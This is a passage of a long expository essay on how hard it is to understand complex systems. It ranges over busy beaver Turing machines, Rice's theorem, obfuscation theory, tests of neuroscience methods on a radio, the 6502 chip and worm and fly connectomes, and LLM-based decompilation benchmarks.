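Antihydra was still unsolved at the end of October 2026. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 undecided six-state machines on 30 October, counting equivalent machines once, down from 964 in early September. AI solvers made much of September's progress, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026). Even a complete list of halting machines might be awkward to use, since the current six-state champion runs for so many steps that nobody could physically write out the number in standard notation, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025). Blanchard and colleagues predict that S(6) will never be proved, deliberately echoing an earlier prediction by Brady that turned out to be wrong.

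Slightly larger machines can encode famous problems. One with 25 states searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, so it halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia published a 120-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the primes are distributed, is false. On 20 November Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported a claimed proof of the hypothesis. If the proof is correct, new mathematics has shown that Shunia's machine runs forever, though the machine's table has not changed.

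For some machines, standard axioms may be too weak to prove that they never halt. By October 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, enthusiasts had built a 215-state machine that works through every possible proof in ZF set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. The first such machine, in 2016, had 7,910 states. If ZF is consistent, the 215-state machine never halts, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that ZF cannot prove this. Yet one sentence can explain what the machine does and why. Observers of Antihydra also know exactly how it works and can predict its counter billions of rounds ahead, but they don't know whether it ever halts. Skelet #17 is better evidence that a tiny program can be hard to understand, because part of the difficulty was finding out what it was doing at all.

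### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless the property is trivial, meaning that every program has it or none does. For example, no tool can correctly report, for every program, whether it divides its input by ten. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the code contains a multiplication, which is easy to check.

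The proof relies on the halting problem. If a tool H could always determine correctly whether a program halts on a given input, someone could write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. If it does, D loops forever; otherwise, D halts. Given its own text, D would halt exactly when it doesn't halt, so H cannot exist.

Now imagine a tool R that recognises division by ten. For any program M and any input w, write a new program Q:

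1. Run M on w and ignore the output.
2. If that finishes, read a number x and return x/10.

Q divides by ten if M halts on w, and otherwise never returns anything. R could therefore determine whether M halts on w by checking whether Q divides by ten, which would solve the halting problem. The same construction works for any other nontrivial property if step 2 runs a program that has that property. If a program that never returns anything also has the property, the argument uses the opposite property instead.

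Rice's theorem rules out a single tool that is right about all programs. It allows tools that sometimes give no answer, and it leaves open whether somebody can understand a particular program. The busy beaver deciders were correct whenever they gave a verdict, and the machines they left undecided were settled by thirteen handmade proofs. Some six-state machines are still undecided, and at a few hundred states the usual axioms cannot settle every machine. So Rice's theorem implies that some programs will always require new ideas, but it gives no reason to expect trouble with any particular program.

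Theorems about undecidability assume unlimited memory, which real computers lack. A function of one 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and if it always finishes quickly, a computer can try them all. A function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, far too many to try. On real computers, then, an investigator is usually limited by the amount of work required, which these theorems do not measure.

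### Programs built to resist understanding

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. Companies use it to protect trade secrets, and criminals use it to hide what malware does. An ideal obfuscator would turn a program into a "black box", so that someone with the code could learn from it only what they could learn by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs.

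Barak and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no obfuscator can scramble every program so that its code reveals nothing more than its inputs and outputs do. Their counterexample is a program with two modes that contains two long random numbers, α and β. The first mode returns β for the input α and 0 for anything else. The second takes another program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Someone who can only send inputs will almost certainly never guess α, so they cannot tell this program from one whose first mode always returns 0. Someone who has the code can tell them apart by feeding the first mode into the second, which returns 1 however thoroughly the code has been scrambled.

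Under a standard cryptographic assumption, it is possible to construct programs whose original source code anyone can reconstruct from any efficient working version. These programs are contrived, and the result does not show that the source code of ordinary software is impossible to hide.

The same paper proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. Its definition uses circuits, which are programs that take inputs of a fixed length and always finish. An efficient randomised procedure O qualifies if O(C) gives the same output as C on every input, and if the following holds for any two circuits C₀ and C₁ of equal size that always give the same outputs. For every efficient test A,

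|Pr[A(O(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ ε(λ).

Here λ is a security setting that the user can raise, though doing so makes the program larger and slower. The term ε(λ) shrinks faster than 1/λᵏ for every fixed k, so nobody with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than guessing which circuit was the input.

Compilers can replace a division by ten with a multiplication and a shift that always give the same result. If the two versions were padded to the same size, an obfuscator of this kind would hide which one the programmer wrote, but its output could still be easy to read. With unlimited time, an obfuscator could list all circuits in a fixed order and output the first one that computes the same function. It would turn both versions into the same circuit, which satisfies the definition perfectly, and that circuit might be a tidy division by ten. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007)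 showed that the output of an efficient obfuscator of this kind leaks no more than any other equivalent program of about the same size.

For years nobody knew whether efficient indistinguishability obfuscation was possible. Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate in 2013, but it relied on new mathematical objects, and cryptanalysts broke several versions of them. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave a construction whose security follows from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied. Two concern how hard it is to solve linear equations that contain errors. The third concerns pairings, an operation on certain elliptic curves, and the fourth concerns very simple generators of random-looking bits.

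A year later the same three researchers removed one of the assumptions about noisy equations. Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) replaced the assumption about bit generators with another about noisy equations. These changes leave a narrower set of assumptions that is easier to study, but each version still depends on pairings, which a large quantum computer could break. The constructions are also far too slow for ordinary software. Commercial obfuscators use faster methods that have no comparable proof, so only trials can establish how much they delay an investigator.

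If the assumptions hold, no efficient method can always recover a readable description of a program. Sahai and Waters showed in 2013 how to hide a secret key inside an encryption program that anyone may read and run. The programmer wrote a short, clear account of that program, yet a reader can't extract the key from the code in any realistic amount of time. The theory leaves a huge middle ground between this case and programs whose source can always be recovered, and almost all the software people use falls there.

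### Two measures besides size

Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of an object's shortest description, so theorists have looked for measures that also capture structure or effort. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett defined *logical depth* as the time it takes to produce an object from a description that is close to the shortest. If K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the depth of x at slack s is the running time of the fastest program that outputs x and is at most K(x) + s bits long.

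A list recording whether each of the 181,385,789 five-state machines halts takes up about 23 megabytes, at one bit per machine. Now that we know S(5), a short program can produce the list by running every machine for up to 47,176,870 steps, which may take as many as 8.6 × 10¹⁵ steps in total. Adding the deciders would make the program much faster but also longer, which is why the definition of depth has to fix how much longer than the shortest program a program may be. A million 7s and a million die rolls are both shallow, because a shortest program for either can print it quickly. The digits of pi are also shallow, because there are fast methods for computing them. Depth measures the work of producing an object from its description, not the work an investigator must do to find a description from the object.

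*Sophistication*, which the computer scientist Moshe Koppel introduced in the 1980s, separates an object's regularities from its accidents. It considers descriptions in two parts, a program p that always halts and some data d, such that p turns d into x. With a small slack c, the sophistication of x is the length of the shortest p for which

|p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c.

For the million die rolls, p only has to convert bits into digits, while d holds all 415 kilobytes, so the list has very high Kolmogorov complexity and almost no sophistication. Sophistication would not reliably separate the working parts of a genome from its junk, because it would sort letters by pattern and not by function. A vital gene whose letters followed no visible rule would count as noise. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity or sophistication in general. Antunes and Fortnow proved in 2009 that the most sophisticated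 strings encode solutions to the halting problem, as busy beaver numbers do.

### When is there a shortcut?

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that nobody can predict what they will do much faster than by running them step by step. His favourite example, Rule 30, is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At each step, a cell takes its left neighbour's value if the cell and its right neighbour are both 0, and the opposite of that value otherwise. If the row starts with a single 1, the successive values of that cell look random. If Wolfram is right, someone could know every rule of such a system and still have to run it to find out what it does.

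Critics object that Wolfram inferred this mostly from looking at pictures. Computer scientists had already proved in the 1960s that some problems inherently take longer than others, but that doesn't show that any particular natural system lacks a shortcut. In 2019 Wolfram was offering a prize for a proof about Rule 30. The busy beavers also give a reason for caution. The five-state champion runs for 47 million steps that look like a mess, but Michel's rules replace them with fifteen lines of arithmetic. Even Antihydra has a partial shortcut. Whether its next t values are even or odd depends only on the last t binary digits of x, so a program by the mathematician Greg Kuperberg works on those digits separately and updates the rest with one multiplication by 3ᵗ.

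Another objection is that people rarely need every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) grouped the cells of simple systems like Rule 30 into blocks and looked for simpler rules that the blocks would follow exactly. They found such rules for 240 of the 256 systems in this family, including some that can imitate any computer, but not for Rule 30. So a system may have no shortcut at the level of single cells and still be easy to predict at a coarser level, which is usually where engineers and doctors want answers.

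### Worst cases and ordinary systems

A proof that no method can analyze every program needs only one counterexample, which can be designed for the purpose. In the halting proof, program D is built to do the opposite of what its analyzer predicts. Ordinary software has to satisfy customers, and its authors usually had some reason to believe it would work, so a reader can hope to rediscover that reason. For example, the compiler's replacement of a division with a strange multiplication saves time, and the compiler makes the same replacement every time the same situation occurs.

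Genomes also evolved without any pressure to be easy or hard for an analyst to understand. The five-state Turing machines are perhaps the nearest thing in mathematics to programs that nobody designed. General methods worked on all but thirteen of them, but this is limited evidence about genomes, because a great many of the machines simply loop and a genome is not a random draw from a list of possible genomes. Brubaker notes that some researchers expected the longest-running machines to be "spaghetti code" with no higher-level description. So far, the most notable ones have all had fairly simple descriptions. That may partly be because people write about the machines they manage to understand.

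A system can be hard to understand even if no adversary designed it to be. Even without anything like Antihydra in them, an operating system can be hard to understand because it has millions of lines of code, each of which makes sense, and a cell because it has thousands of molecules that affect one another.

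## Testing biologists' methods on a radio, a chip and complete maps of nerve wiring

A trial can show how well investigators cope with ordinary systems like these, which theorems about all possible programs can't do. If investigators study a machine that engineers already understand, others can compare their findings with the correct account, called the ground truth. Without a ground truth, biologists who fail to explain a cell or a brain can't easily tell whether their methods are unsuitable or they just need more data.

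### Repairing a radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) tested biologists' methods in a thought experiment. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, and more than 23,000 had appeared on one protein, p53, yet its role seemed to become more mysterious as the papers accumulated. Lazebnik suspected that the methods were at fault, so he imagined his colleagues using them on a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components, knowing only that it should play music.

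The biologists start by getting many identical working radios. They open them, sort the parts by shape and colour, and publish papers on what happens when they change the colours. Then they remove parts one at a time, much as geneticists delete genes to see which ones an organism needs. A researcher finds a wire whose loss stops the music. It leads to a long extendable rod, which is named the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere finds that some radios play without the rod but need a graphite object, which is named the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which part the radio needs, and names it the Undoubtedly Most Important Component.

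Anyone who knows radios will guess that the rod and the graphite object are aerials for different wavebands. The biologists' findings are all correct, and they even allow some repairs, since a burnt part looks different from the same part in a working radio. But the method fails when the problem is a part that somebody has to tune. A simple radio selects a station with a coil of inductance L and a capacitor of capacitance C, which together respond most strongly at the frequency

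f = 1/(2π√(LC)).

A 200-microhenry coil and a 127-picofarad capacitor tune the radio to about 1,000 kilohertz. If the capacitance drifts up by 20%, the frequency falls to about 913 kilohertz and the radio loses the station, although every part is present, undamaged and in the right place. Lowering the inductance by a sixth would bring the station back, so the correct value of each part depends on the other. Removing the parts one at a time would show that the radio needs both, but would not reveal this dependence.

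Lazebnik thought a trained repairman would succeed because engineers have a better language. A circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives the value of each part, so an engineer can recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device and calculate what it will do. A biologist's diagram typically puts a favourite protein in the middle and joins it to everything else with two-way arrows. Lazebnik wanted biology students to learn a formal, quantitative language, as engineering students do. Some colleagues thought cells were too complex for this. He replied that a method that fails on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a harder one.

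The radio test was a thought experiment, and language is probably not the only difference between the biologists and the repairman. The repairman also knows what radios are for and what kinds of circuit they usually contain. The diagram matters too. Lazebnik jokes that his radio was still broken partly because he had lost its diagram.

### Neuroscience on a games console

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) actually tested biologists' methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that in nearly identical versions ran the Apple I computer and the Atari games console. Jonas explains the choice in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*: "unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level".

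An earlier project had dissolved the chip's packaging in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated each game as a behaviour and could record the state of every transistor and wire. The simulator only started the games up, because it was too slow for anyone to play them and had no joystick.

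How a processor works is already known, and computer science students learn it as a hierarchy. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves numbers between small stores called registers or does arithmetic on them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, an adder contains logic gates, and a gate is a handful of transistors. The study tested how much of this hierarchy the standard analyses of neuroscience would recover.

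The first analysis sorted transistors in one region into types by their connections, as neuroscientists sort neurons. It separated transistors that store a bit in time with the chip's clock from those that mostly act as inverters, which turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Another group controlled the flow of data between three registers and a shared data line. These roles are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and a list of roles doesn't explain how the chip executes an instruction.

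Jonas and Kording then imitated brain damage by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) The 186 transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which one game happens to need at start-up and another doesn't. It would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", because Donkey Kong is a program in a cartridge and no transistor is specialised for it. The result predicts what the same damage will do to the same game, but it probably wouldn't carry over to a fourth.

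Neuroscientists also look for neurons whose firing rate varies with some feature of the outside world. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, the electrical pulse of a neuron, and compared spike rates with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors spiked much more often at particular brightnesses, but none of the five they show has a direct role in setting the brightness. The pattern probably arose because the game was passing through different stages.

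Most pairs among 64 of the chip's transistors were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that the transistors work independently. But a model that assumed independence was very poor at predicting how often many of them switched together. Recordings from real neurons show both results, and neuroscientists have taken the combination as a clue to how neurons interact. The chip produces it with very simple interactions. Averaging the activity within regions of the chip also produced rhythms much like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation and revealed little about it.

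Another analysis tried to infer which regions influence which. *Granger causality* compares two predictions of a signal Y, one from Y's own past and one that also uses the past of another signal X:

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + a₂₀Yₜ₋₂₀ + error

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + a₂₀Yₜ₋₂₀ + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + b₂₀Xₜ₋₂₀ + error

X is said to Granger-cause Y if the past values of X and Y together predict Y clearly better than the past values of Y alone. On the chip, this method correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip was running Pitfall, and it linked two independent parts of the instruction decoder when the chip was running Donkey Kong.

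Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns that could be added together in varying amounts to approximate the recording. They compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns followed opposite phases of the chip's clock, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. This was perhaps the study's best result, but knowing that a chip has a clock is a small part of knowing how it computes. The result also relied on their choosing the number six by hand to make the patterns easy to interpret, and on their already having the list of signals to match them with.

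### How much the chip experiment proves

The machine-learning specialist Gaël Varoquaux, quoted by a commenter on Slashdot, said that the 6502 chip is about as different from a brain as it could be. Neurons are slower than transistors, work in parallel on a far greater scale and have thousands of times as many inputs. Jonas and Kording accept this, but answer that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has one kind of part and no randomness, and an experimenter can record or change anything in it.

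That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because looking for the parts behind a single function is more promising in a brain than in the chip. Engineers designed the 6502 to run any program, so every game uses the same adder, and a search for parts specific to one game was likely to fail. Jonas and Kording concede that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised. Researchers can learn something about speech from damage to Broca's area, even if the damage doesn't explain how people produce sentences.

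They also concede that three games at start-up are a narrow set of behaviours. Disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had performed the same arithmetic operation at every step. Neuroscientists face the same problem, since even a simple laboratory task makes an animal see, pay attention and move at the same time. The study used classic methods that graduate students learn, and newer ones might do better, especially methods designed to find hierarchy. Jonas and Kording suggest testing newer methods on chips, and researchers have since applied the same kind of test to artificial neural networks.

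The study shows that, even with complete data, these methods can produce results that look just like published neuroscience while leaving the investigator far from an explanation. It doesn't prove that the methods fail on brains. *A dynamical perspective*, a 2024 review, describes a similar situation in studies of gene regulation in single cells, which have yielded a great deal of data but often no satisfying account of the regulatory networks.

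Jonas and Kording thought better theories were the most obvious way to make progress. Someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. Similar knowledge lets a reader recognise a strange multiplication as division by ten, and it may explain why engineers find chips easier to understand than biologists find cells.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The chip's wiring diagram did not explain how the chip worked, but it did allow a perfect simulation. Neuroscientists hope for something similar from a *connectome*, the complete map of connections between neurons in a nervous system. They published the first in 1986, for the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Making it took a decade of tracing neurons with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images (Kyllmann and Keesey, *Connectomes*, 2026). Forty years later, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) still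 calls the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour unresolved.

The main reason is that the map leaves out much of what a simulation needs. Engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. A connectome shows that one neuron has ten synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals) onto another, but not how strong they are, and often not whether they excite or inhibit the second neuron.

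Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, genetically altered worms so that light could activate a single neuron and active neurons would fluoresce. They stimulated neurons one at a time in 113 immobilised worms and watched how other neurons in the head responded. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

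They compared these responses with a simulation that took the strength of each connection from the connectome and its sign from gene activity. Pairs that should have responded strongly did tend to respond more than others. Overall, though, the predictions were poor, with a negative value of

R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)².

A perfect prediction gives an R² of 1. A negative R² means that guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate. Using a computer to optimize the strengths and signs of the known connections improved the fit, but it was still poor.

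One cause is that neurons also signal without synapses, by releasing chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it, but all three responded strongly. In mutant worms that cannot release these chemicals normally, the responses shrank or vanished, and the wiring predicted signals across the whole head somewhat better. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way.

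The simulation's assumptions, such as those about timing, may account for some of the errors. The altered worms also crawled at a fifth of the normal speed or less when free to move. But the measured responses predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the wiring did, so they contain information that the map lacks.

Later models have relied more on recordings of activity. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) presents a model that matches the activity of a core group of neurons that drive forward and backward crawling. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (2025) notes that each worm's neural dynamics are unique and that worms can learn within a minute. Even a measured map, if averaged over many trials, therefore cannot explain how a worm's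 behaviour changes from one moment to the next.

### A fly brain in simulation

Given the worm's record, simulations of the fruit fly have worked surprisingly well. In 2024 a consortium published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of it, with about 127,400 neurons, into a simulation so simple that it fits in a few lines. If u is a neuron's voltage above its resting level and g is the input it has recently received, both in millivolts, then with time in milliseconds

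du/dt = (g − u)/20 and dg/dt = −g/5.

When a neuron fires, it adds 0.275 millivolts per synapse to the g of each neuron it excites, or subtracts that amount if it inhibits them. The researchers adjusted only this number. A neuron fires when u reaches 7 millivolts, and then resets. Solving the equations for a single burst of input shows that u peaks at about 16% of the starting value of g, so roughly 160 synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire. Every neuron follows the same rule and stays silent without input. An algorithm predicted from microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, which determines whether it excites or inhibits other neurons.

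They used the model to predict what would happen in living flies. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation always activated a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections at random, this happened in only one of 100 simulations. Of 164 predictions they could check, 91% were correct.

That percentage makes the model look slightly better than it is, because it includes a screen of 106 cell types, most of which have no effect. In the screen, the researchers used light to switch on each type in living flies and watched for the proboscis to move. The model predicted movement for 11 types, 10 of them correctly, and missed 4 others that did cause movement. It was therefore right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting no movement for every type would have been right for 92, or 87%. Outside this screen,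 the model was right 84% of the time.

Nobody would have made the model's best predictions from the existing literature. Earlier work suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

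In another case, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae have similar numbers of synapses (103 and 78) onto the same grooming neuron. The model again correctly predicted that only the first group would activate it robustly. Shiu and colleagues then found three inhibitory neurons in the simulation that seem to block the second group's effect, because silencing them removed the block. They had not yet tested this explanation in flies, but the example shows how a simulation can help an investigator find one.

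The model failed to reproduce the effect of one cell type, which makes the proboscis extend by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits others. In the model, that neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. The model also failed on a cell type that apparently works through a slower kind of chemical signal, similar to those that led to wrong predictions in the worm.

Sometimes researchers can infer what a circuit does from the map, without a simulation. The fly's visual system consists of many repeats of similar circuits, and researchers noticed from the wiring alone that cells called Dm3 fall into three subtypes, each aligned along a different axis of the eye. According to Kyllmann and Keesey, the researchers inferred a circuit for detecting shapes, and recordings from living flies later confirmed its function. Kyllmann and Keesey also report that researchers used a simulation of the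 nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, to identify a three-neuron circuit that generates the rhythm of walking. The simulation correctly predicted that activating another, untested neuron would also move the legs rhythmically.

### Walking with the wrong brain

Having a simulated brain move a virtual body is a weaker test than it sounds. In early 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of a simulated fly brain controlling a virtual body. The company's statement, which Human Progress reposted as *The first multi behavior brain upload*, attributes the fly's behaviours to the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics. But the company had used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to train networks that connected the brain to the body.

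Two weeks later, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton answered with a "digital sphinx". They connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a fly's virtual body through a network trained in the same way. The body walked like a fly, although worms have no legs. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who suspects that any random network might work as well. Philip Shiu, who built the 2024 model and is now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's fly was not a full copy.

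Reviewers of *The digital sphinx* asked Brunton's team to try a random network, which the team had not done. One reviewer pointed out that crawling is also rhythmic, so the worm's circuits may have supplied a useful rhythm. This model was obviously absurd because it had a worm's brain, but the reviews also included the harder question of how anyone would tell if the brain had come from a fly. One good test, which Shiu and colleagues had used in 2024, is to shuffle the wiring. Another is to silence particular neurons and see whether the model and the animal change in the same way.

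The problem returned in September 2026, when researchers released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) counts about 166,700 neurons in it. Programmers soon used the map to play Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examines the code of several demonstrations, and Mineault concluded that most lacked a working loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player had overlearned a single track and made little use of what it saw. Others relied so heavily on training around the connectome that the connectome itself hardly mattered.

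A more careful attempt followed in November. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports that researchers at the Janelia campus in Virginia had linked the nerve cord's motor neurons to all 96 of the fly's leg muscles, and its sensory neurons to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, neurons descending from the brain showed patterns of activity like those in living flies. Activating these neurons as the virtual fly walked forward made it turn. This match in neural activity is much better evidence for the model than a realistic walk, though the team had not yet released the model for others to test.

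### Emulation without explanation

The simulated 6502 shows that a system can be emulated perfectly without being explained. A computer can run the simulation from a list of the chip's connections and the behaviour of a transistor, with no information about adders or registers. If biologists could measure every neuron and synapse as precisely, they could presumably emulate a nervous system in the same way and still not know how it works.

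An emulation can predict the effect of any change, but it falls short of full understanding because each prediction requires a separate run. Testing every transistor in the 6502 takes 3,510 runs, every pair takes about 6.2 million, and every group of three takes about 7.2 billion. An engineer who knows where the adder is can predict without running anything that breaking its carry circuit will spoil any sum that needs to carry a digit. The engineer can also work backwards from a desired effect to the change that would produce it, whereas someone with only the emulation has to search.

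An AI built by copying a brain would therefore not need a theory of intelligence, which is the main attraction of the idea, but it would need an enormous amount of measurement. Mineault reports that correcting the first version of the female fly's connectome took 33 person-years, and Kyllmann and Keesey estimate that a human brain has up to 850,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a human connectome would take up to about 28 million person-years, so software would have to do nearly all of the correcting. Work on worms suggests that even a flawless map would not be enough without measurements of how the cells signal. People also depend on learning far more than flies do, so a copy would have to preserve the connection strengths that experience has changed.

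Developers might be tempted to fill the gaps by training, as Eon did. But as the digital sphinx shows, such a system could behave like the original in every situation its developers tested and still differ in others. A faithful copy would avoid that problem, and its owners could save, restore and experiment on it in ways no neuroscientist can with a living brain. But making it more capable or changing what it cared about would be hard, because the owners, like the person whose brain they had copied, wouldn't know how it works.

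## Controlled trials of reverse-engineering compiled programs

Compiled programs allow a cleaner experiment than a chip or a fly. Experimenters can write a program, keep its source code as the ground truth, and compile it in several ways. All the versions do the same thing, so if investigators understand one version less well than another, the encoding is the likely cause.

### What compilation removes

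Suppose a shop's software contains this function, written in the language C:

```c
struct customer { int id; int balance; };

/* Refuse the sale if the customer can't cover it. */
int can_afford(struct customer *c, int price) {
    return c->balance >= price;
}
```

The function returns 1 if the customer's balance covers the price and 0 if it doesn't. For an ordinary PC processor, a compiler can reduce it to nine bytes, shown here in hexadecimal:

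```
31 C0 39 77 04 0F 9D C0 C3
```

The compiled code contains neither the comment nor the names, although a binary can include a separate table of names, called symbols, which companies often delete before release. The only trace of the customer record is the byte 04, which gives the balance's position, four bytes after the start of the record.

Another programmer, working with a list of numbers, might write this:

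```c
int second_is_enough(int *list, int minimum) {
    return list[1] >= minimum;
}
```

C counts from zero, so `list[1]` is the second number in the list. This function compiles to the same nine bytes, so a reader can't tell from them whether the programmer was thinking about customers or lists. Other parts of the program might make that clear, for example if they print "insufficient funds" when the answer is 0.

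Compilers also rearrange larger programs. Kohli and colleagues mention that compilers often copy a short function into every place that uses it, and repeat the body of a loop several times so that the processor jumps back less often. The boundaries between functions in the binary then no longer match those in the source.

### How a decompiler works

A conventional decompiler, such as the free program Ghidra, works through a binary in stages. On the nine bytes above, it would go roughly as follows:

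1. Disassembly translates the bytes into processor instructions. Here they set the result to 0, compare the number four bytes past the first input with the second input, change the result to 1 if the first number is at least as large, and return. Instructions vary in length, so the starting point matters. If the disassembler started one byte late, the first instruction would appear to shift the digits of some unrelated number in memory.
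2. The decompiler rewrites the instructions in an intermediate representation, a small set of simple operations that is the same for every type of processor. It then traces where each value comes from and where it goes, which lets it merge the four instructions into one statement.
3. Control-flow recovery looks for loops and conditions. A binary has only jumps, so the decompiler divides the code into blocks that run straight through and draws an arrow for each jump. An arrow back to an earlier block usually means a loop, and a fork whose branches rejoin usually means an "if". This function has only one block.
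4. Type inference works out what kind of data each value is. The code uses the first input as an address, so it must point to something. The comparison allows for negative numbers, so the values are probably signed integers. Nothing here distinguishes a record from a list.
5. The decompiler prints text that resembles C, with placeholders for the missing names:

```c
int FUN_1(long param_1, int param_2) {
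    return param_2 <= *(int *)(param_1 + 4);
}
```

Decompiled code can be correct but unhelpful, with names such as `param_1`. Kohli and colleagues say decompilers preserve a program's low-level behaviour well, but can fail on obfuscated or heavily optimised code, and tend to fill their output with `goto` statements where no familiar loop or condition fits. A language model can rewrite the output as more natural code, and might guess from the surrounding program that `param_1` is a customer, but it can also change what the code does while making it look better.

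### Readable code and correct code

To see how often that happens, Kohli and colleagues tested eight versions of published methods that use language models. They compiled 500 C functions for nine types of processor, at five levels of optimisation, with and without symbols, which gave 45,000 samples. They counted 53 measures of success in 22 earlier papers and chose seven for their own trial. The table shows results on three of those seven measures for some of the methods.

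| Method | Gives the right outputs | Recompiles to the original bytes | Change in readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 58% | 22% | +0.05 |
| FidelityGPT | 35% | 17% | +0.42 |
| SK2Decompile | 33% | 19% | +0.33 |
| DeGPT | 25% | 10% | +0.31 |
| LLM4Decompile, without a conventional decompiler | 5% | 4% | −0.47 |

The readability score combines 31 features of the text, and the table compares each method's code with the conventional decompiler's output. Agent4Decompile was the most reliable method by far, but its code was hardly easier to read than the decompiler output it started with. FidelityGPT produced the most readable code, but about two thirds of its functions failed, so an analyst who judged by readability would choose the wrong tool for finding out what a program does.

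Much of Agent4Decompile's accuracy comes from a loop in which the model receives error messages and tries again. Kohli and colleagues tested a simpler version of this loop on 50 functions. One round of compiler errors raised the share of correct functions by about a quarter, but cut the gain in readability by 18%, because the model added defensive code to make the function compile. Correctness and readability often conflict in this way, but both rose, by about 9% and 14%, when a second model reviewed the code instead.

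They also tested programs written in other languages. After one round of feedback from compiler errors, models successfully turned 12% of compiled C++ functions back into C++, but 27% when they could write C instead. For Fortran, the figures were 11% and 29%. The models rebuilt more functions in C than in the original language, which is a good reason not to treat a working reconstruction as recovered source code. The functions came from a public collection that the models may have seen in training, so the absolute scores are less reliable than the comparisons.

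### One program, many binaries

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes SRE-Bench, a test that uses whole programs and first appeared in August 2026. The team includes staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the benchmark tests. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs, averaging about 16,900 lines, and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them.

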